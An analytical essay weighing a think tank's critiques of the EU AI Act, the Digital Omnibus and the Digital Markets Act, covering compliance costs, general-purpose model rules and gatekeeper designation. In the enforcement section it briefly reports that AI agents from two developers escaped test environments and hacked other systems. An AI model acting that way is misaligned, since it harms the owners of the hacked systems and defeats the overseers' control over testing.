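ICLE's submission cites several economists' studies of the effects of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Giorgio Presidente and Carl Benedikt Frey found that the law reduced the profits of affected companies by an average of 8.1% and their sales by 2.2%. Small IT firms' profits fell by 12.1% and large ones' by 4.6%. Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%, and that EU companies responded by storing 26% less of it. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

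Profits fell more than sales, and ICLE infers from this that compliance costs caused most of the damage. That does not follow, because ordinary fixed costs can also make profits fall more than sales. A company with sales of €100, costs of €60 that rise and fall with sales, and fixed costs of €30 makes a profit of €10. If its sales fall by 2.2%, its profit falls by nearly 9%, to about €9.12, without any compliance cost. The gap between small and large firms is better evidence for ICLE, since a fixed compliance cost would produce it.

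That gap is the finding most likely to apply to the AI Act, whose paperwork also costs small companies proportionally more. The size of the losses is less likely to apply, because the GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heavy requirements cover particular uses. The GDPR also restricts the use of data, which many digital businesses need every day.

ICLE cites research showing that Google and Meta gained market share among suppliers of web technology after the GDPR took effect. One explanation it offers is that a company with many services can obtain consent for all of them at once. The AI Act has no such consent rule, so any advantage it gives large companies would have to come from compliance costs alone.

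### Does the Act protect large American companies or punish them?

ICLE argues both that the Act shields incumbents and that it falls disproportionately on large American companies. Both claims can be true, because a large company may dislike paying $15.2 million a year and still gain if the same rules keep a rival out. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, $15.2 million is about 0.004% of its 2024 revenue.

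In its complaint about trade barriers, ICLE says the Act "insulates incumbent EU-based firms" from American challengers. That may happen in medical devices or industrial machinery, where Europe has strong companies that already have quality management systems. But most of the dominant companies in AI are American, and the start-ups in Liebl and Klein's survey expected large US technology companies and AI start-ups outside the EU to benefit most. Small European firms also have more to lose than small American ones, because a European start-up usually sells at home first, while an American start-up can ignore the EU until it has grown. The entrenchment argument is therefore a better reason for Europeans to worry about the Act than for the US government to object to it.

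ICLE's argument about fines is weaker still. ICLE says that because fines depend on worldwide turnover, a global US company risks more than an EU company "of comparable size" that operates mainly in Europe. If "comparable size" means equal worldwide turnover, both companies face the same maximum fine. The US company risks more only if the phrase means equal sales within Europe, and in that case a European company with large sales abroad would also risk more.

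### The case for the Act

The Act's defenders respond to the argument about small firms by pointing to the Act's support measures. Small firms get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under an authority's supervision, as well as lower assessment fees and simpler documentation. The Act mentions small and medium-sized firms 38 times, according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu. ICLE replies that these measures are unlikely to offset the cost of compliance. The appliedAI researchers, who are friendlier to the Act, also find it unclear how much money the measures will save. So far there is little sign that investors are avoiding high-risk products. In the appliedAI data, high-risk start-ups had raised an average of €7.16 million, compared with €5.66 million for low-risk ones, although investors may not yet be accounting for future compliance costs.

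A second defence is that regulation makes people more willing to use AI. The Commission told Tech Monitor in 2021 that the Act would increase public trust and help European companies export. Mueller answered that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" holding back European start-ups. Neither side offered data, so this benefit is as speculative as many of the costs.

The argument for a single rulebook is stronger. A company that follows the AI Act can sell in 27 countries, some of which would probably have written their own laws without it. ICLE has cited the cost of conflicting state laws in the United States as a reason for restraint. In its trade comments, it also quotes Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, on an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers within Europe amount to a 110% tariff on services. Common rules are the usual way to remove such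 barriers. The benefit shrinks if national authorities interpret the Act differently or if it overlaps with other EU laws. For this reason, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, propose changes to particular rules. In their policy brief, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), they recommend resolving overlaps between laws without weakening the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

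Europe was also behind in AI before the Act existed. Liebl and Klein of appliedAI cite OECD figures showing that in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, the EU attracted 6% of the world's investment in AI start-ups, compared with 23% for China and 53% for the United States. They add that German start-ups have less access to venture capital, skilled staff and computing power than American ones. The Act cannot have caused this earlier gap, though it could make it harder to close.

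### The Digital Omnibus on AI

By late 2025, European critics were making some of the same complaints as ICLE. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Draghi called for a suspension of the high-risk rules. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti supported the Act's goals on behalf of an association of small digital firms, but warned that technical standards, sandboxes and guidance were missing. He argued that small companies, unlike large ones, could not manage without them.

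In November 2025, a few weeks after ICLE finished its comments, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to a Council of the EU note, it did so because member states were late in naming authorities and assessment bodies, and companies had no agreed standards for meeting the high-risk requirements, which would have made compliance more expensive. The Commission first wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The adopted version instead sets fixed dates that postpone the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for systems inside regulated products by a year. The Commission also proposed extending some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, known as small mid-caps.

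The delay helps with two of ICLE's complaints. Companies can spread the cost over more time, and they will know better what the law requires once the standards are finished. But the Omnibus mostly changes the timetable, not the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the appliedAI researchers note. ACT | The App Association's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) reminded small developers that the August 2026 transparency duties still applied.

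ICLE had asked US negotiators to seek four changes: recognition of assessments that follow American standards, votes for American organisations in the European standards bodies, a narrower reach for the Act outside the EU, and data rules that specify results instead of methods. The Omnibus's main measures include none of them.

In its work on American law, ICLE recommends waiting to gather evidence. The delay also differs from that approach because it postpones duties to keep logs and technical documentation. Until December 2027, providers of hiring software do not have to keep these records, which would help show whether the high-risk rules are worth their cost.

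## 2024 to 2026: general-purpose AI and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. ICLE has written much less about these rules than about high-risk systems. Its views appear mainly in a 2024 blog post and one sentence of the 2025 trade comments. It has published little on the code of practice, voluntary commitments that providers can sign to help show that they comply. It has written far more about whether the DMA should cover AI, a question closer to its background in competition law.

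### The rules for general-purpose models

In *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, Stout (2024) compared the Act's idea of systemic risk with the Hand formula, a test for negligence in American law. Under the formula, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A company that won't spend €1 million to avoid a 1% chance of a €500 million accident is negligent, because the expected harm is €5 million. Courts apply this test case by case. The Act instead presumes that every model above a certain size poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to act before any harm occurs. Stout feared that regulators would use the label to influence how companies such as Mistral and Anthropic release their products. He wanted the EU not to block AI "absent evidence of tangible harms".

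The provider can sell the model while it carries out the extra duties, so the presumption does not block anything by itself. Stout's standard is therefore more relevant to how the Commission uses its power to restrict models than to the duties. The standard also works poorly for rare disasters, because the first tangible evidence of the risk may be the disaster itself.

In its trade comments, ICLE instead complains that whether a system counts as general-purpose AI depends on assessments of "significant impact", which later rules will refine. This misreads the Act. Article 3(63), which Springlex's *Article 51* reproduces, defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. "Significant impact" is part of the definition of systemic risk, a label that applies only to models that are already general-purpose. Even for that label, the main test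 in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act explains in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

About three months before ICLE's comments, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) had also set a computing threshold for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather does not count, however large it is. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more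 than a third of the original training computation. Most start-ups that adapt a large model will stay far below that threshold.

Some uncertainty remains about which models count as posing systemic risk. Providers must estimate their training computation to within 30%, so an estimate of 8 × 10^24 operations is acceptable even if the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A provider that contests the systemic-risk label must also carry out the extra duties while the Commission decides. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) objects that the computing thresholds measure only one dimension. It is hard to satisfy both critics, because a fixed number is a poor measure of danger, and expert judgement, which may be a better one, is less predictable.

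Stout also worried about the Act's copyright rules, which require providers to honor rightsholders' opt-outs from AI training. He thought such fixed rules could stop rightsholders and developers from creating a new market through bargaining. But the right to opt out also gives publishers something to sell, so it could just as easily start that bargaining.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained three powers over providers of general-purpose models, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* had noted in advance. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic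 and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Hacking is a tangible harm, so these investigations would meet Stout's standard. They fit less well with ICLE's broader advice to wait for evidence before writing rules. The Commission already had a law to use when the evidence arrived, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. ICLE could reply that hacking was already illegal, but EU criminal law on hacking covers intentional attacks and is hard to apply if nobody told the agent to attack anything.

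The Act may also fail to cover harm that a model does during testing, before its developer sells it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to such testing. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, since they apply a provider's duties from the start of a model's main training run.

### Is there an AI market?

ICLE's case against putting AI under the DMA begins with how competition lawyers assess a company's market power. They first identify the products that customers treat as substitutes for the company's own. Radic and Stout (2024), in *What Is the Relevant Product Market in AI?*, argue that by this test there is no "AI market", because AI is many different technologies. They also want lawyers to compare AI with human intelligence and the tasks it performs. A company that sold 90% of the AI tools that read X-rays might still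 be unable to raise its prices if hospitals could easily go back to human radiologists.

ICLE used this argument in 2025, when the Commission asked for views on the first review of the DMA. It opposed making AI a core platform service, arguing that a radiology tool does not compete with a protein-folding model. This is true, but a core platform service does not have to be a market. Legislators wrote the DMA so that the Commission would not need to define markets, and the existing categories already mix products that aren't substitutes. For example, "online intermediation services" includes both Booking.com, which lists hotel rooms, and Amazon's marketplace, which lists consumer goods.

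ICLE has a better argument against a narrower category covering services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It cites the economist David Teece's idea that companies in a young industry try many designs before one becomes dominant. ICLE argues that generative AI has no dominant design yet, so fixed rules for today's chatbots could stop developers from trying other features. This is the option-value argument again, and it has the same weakness, because waiting does little harm only if a company can't use the delay to build a position that is hard to undo.

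ICLE also objects to the DMA's standards of proof. A company that meets the size thresholds can avoid designation only with arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption against it, while the Commission can designate a smaller service on qualitative grounds. The Commission designated Apple's iPadOS, which fell below the user thresholds, and left out Apple's iMessage, which met them. ICLE is right that this gives the Commission a lot of discretion, though the iMessage decision shows that a large company can successfully contest designation.

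A further objection concerns Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to a device's features that their own services have. Some companies have used it to request access to Apple's just-in-time compiler, a part of the iPhone's software that attackers could exploit to run their own code. The security risk is real, but the trade comments' description of the DMA's access duties as "categorical and unconditional" goes too far, because Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system.

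### AI agents and the DMA's premises

In 2026 ICLE went further and questioned whether the economics behind the DMA apply to AI. The DMA was designed for services with strong network effects, which become more useful as more people join. A messaging app is little use if your friends aren't on it, but a chatbot is about as useful whether or not other people use it. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, an ICLE white paper, argues that this makes AI less likely to end up with one or two dominant companies. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would have been far less likely to succeed if the large technology companies could have carried their dominance over into AI. The law professor Giuseppe Colangelo makes a similar argument in *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, a post on ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market.

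The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that owning a search engine or a social network is not enough to win in AI models, but weaker evidence that newcomers can do without the large companies. The white paper's notes cite reports that Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and ICLE accepts that newcomers got access to essential inputs through such partnerships. The white paper says that most large technology companies are not serious competitors in foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. But Google is a leading developer, and Amazon has offered its own models since 2023.

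The argument about network effects is strongest for a plain chatbot and weakest for AI agents, which are the white paper's main subject. ICLE itself notes that OpenAI now lets people browse and buy products inside ChatGPT. More shoppers will attract more sellers and vice versa, which is how marketplaces like Amazon's grew. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom ICLE cites, warn that agents may replace one kind of gatekeeper with another and charge suppliers for access to customers.

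ICLE concedes that a few companies dominate cloud computing, that the large platforms control important data and ways of reaching users, and that "waiting too long may allow new gatekeeping positions to harden". It concludes that AI needs its own competition framework and that governments should act "early, but not too early". Few people would disagree with that, but a regulator could not use it to decide when to act.

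ICLE sounds more confident in *The Commission’s Seven Claims, Tested*, its reply to the Commission's review of the DMA. It calls the cloud market only moderately concentrated, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. With Amazon at 32%, Microsoft at 23%, Google at 10%, Alibaba at 4% and IBM at 3%, ICLE puts the index at no more than 2,462. Those five companies contribute 1,678. The other 784 is the square of 28, so ICLE has treated all the remaining companies as a single one with 28% of the market. This overstates concentration, against ICLE's own interest. If none of the remaining companies is larger than IBM, the index is at most about 1,760.

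But ICLE also judges the result by the 2010 US merger guidelines. Under the 2023 guidelines that replaced them, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so ICLE's figure would be over the threshold and the corrected figure just under it. Neither figure measures how hard it is for customers to switch, which matters at least as much. ICLE says customers do switch in response to prices and often use several providers.

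### The opposing case and the Commission's review

Supporters of a stronger DMA worry most about how AI products reach users. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that most people carry one phone and that two operating systems dominate the market. On Google's Android, it says, only Google's Gemini can use the features an assistant needs, such as reading the screen or acting inside other apps, so a rival with a better model could still lose. This counters ICLE's point about the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company can succeed with an app or a website and still be shut out when assistants are built into the operating system.

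The Commission opened proceedings on this problem in January 2026 and published draft measures in April. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a Bruegel working paper, calls the draft well targeted because it would give rival assistants equivalent access to those features. The ICLE white paper cites the same proceedings to argue that the DMA already deals with the large companies' control over distribution. But that argument supports enforcing the DMA and is hard to reconcile with ICLE's request that the US government treat the law as a trade barrier.

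It is harder to decide what to do about a new AI company that becomes a gatekeeper itself. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, wants the Commission to designate the dominant AI assistants immediately as "virtual assistants", a category already in the DMA, and to investigate whether foundation models need a new category. Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, see no significant gaps in how the DMA deals with existing gatekeepers that shut out AI agents, but they accept that an agent could one day shut out others. Goehsl (2026), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, examines AI shopping assistants and proposes closing the gap with a mechanism borrowed from the AI Act.

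Other opponents of extending the DMA say the AI Act already does enough. ITIF's *EU Should Resist Calls to Regulate AI Under the DMA* (2025) warns of regulatory overlap and cites "Article 29" of the AI Act on unfair commercial practices. The passage is actually in recital 29, which refers to existing consumer law. The passage concerns companies that mislead consumers, so it would do little to help an AI developer locked out by a phone maker.

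The Commission published its review of the DMA on 28 April 2026. It concluded that it was too early to amend the DMA, though it may make "targeted changes" for cloud services, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. The Commission did not propose adding a category for AI to the list of core platform services, which was the result ICLE had asked for. It will instead apply the DMA where gatekeepers build AI into services it has already designated, and discuss compliance with those gatekeepers as the technology changes (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The Open Markets Institute called the review a missed opportunity.

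ICLE still objected, saying the Commission "graded its own homework" by counting new browser users and app stores without showing that consumers are better off or that the law caused the changes. It cites a study by Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi, which found that searches for mapping services rose by 21% after Google removed its maps from search results, with no comparable rise in traffic to Google's rivals. People therefore did extra work, and competitors gained little. Wolters Kluwer's *All that Glitters is not a DMA Review* also objects to judging the law by a few positive results.

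The gap for new AI companies has looked smaller since the review. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, as Colangelo notes. The DMA also covers search engines and defines them in much the same way. ChatGPT has offered web search only since late 2024, so it could not meet the DMA's three-year user test before 2027. But the Commission could designate it earlier after a market investigation, without adding AI to the list.

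### How far the two critiques support each other

ICLE criticises both the AI Act and the DMA for imposing duties without proof of harm in the particular case, for using vague terms and, in its view, for falling mainly on American companies. In its trade comments, ICLE says that five of the seven DMA gatekeepers are American. *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting* (Howell, 2026) lists Booking.com in addition to the six companies designated in 2023. ICLE counts Booking.com as European because it is based in Amsterdam, but its parent company is American. By ownership, six of the seven gatekeepers are American and the other, ByteDance, is Chinese.

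That list doesn't prove discrimination, since American companies run most of the largest platforms. ICLE says the criteria focus on "global scale", but except for market value, the thresholds measure turnover and users in the EU. ICLE has stronger evidence about motives. EU officials have linked the DMA to "digital sovereignty", and the Open Markets Institute argues that enforcing the law will help Europe build "sovereign tech alternatives". American pressure may already be affecting enforcement. IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, found that the Commission was publishing more documents about the DMA but making fewer formal decisions.

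The trade comments say that the EU measures they criticise all impose fixed costs that keep smaller American firms out of the market. This is plausible for the AI Act, whose high-risk duties apply to start-ups, but not for the DMA, whose main duties bind only gatekeepers. If anything, those duties raise the largest companies' costs relative to everyone else's.

ICLE's case for patience depends on Easterbrook's premise that competition wears down a monopoly that the law wrongly tolerates. That premise may hold for the DMA, which deals with market power, but it gives much less support for patience with the AI Act, which deals with safety and rights. Competition does not reliably correct hiring software that rejects older applicants, because the customer is the employer. It can even make safety worse if the company that tests its model for longest loses customers to one that releases sooner.

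ICLE also says that AI markets are open and that the AI Act protects incumbents. These claims are compatible if they are about different markets. A start-up selling hiring software could struggle with a €400,000 bill, while OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in March 2026, could easily afford it. So the Act could entrench established companies in hiring software without much effect on competition between the largest models. The general-purpose rules had applied for almost nine months when the Commission published its review, and ICLE's reply still described AI markets as competitive and dynamic. Radic and Stout's argument applies to that description too. If there is no single AI market, ICLE can't infer from the success of a few model developers that AI markets in general are open.
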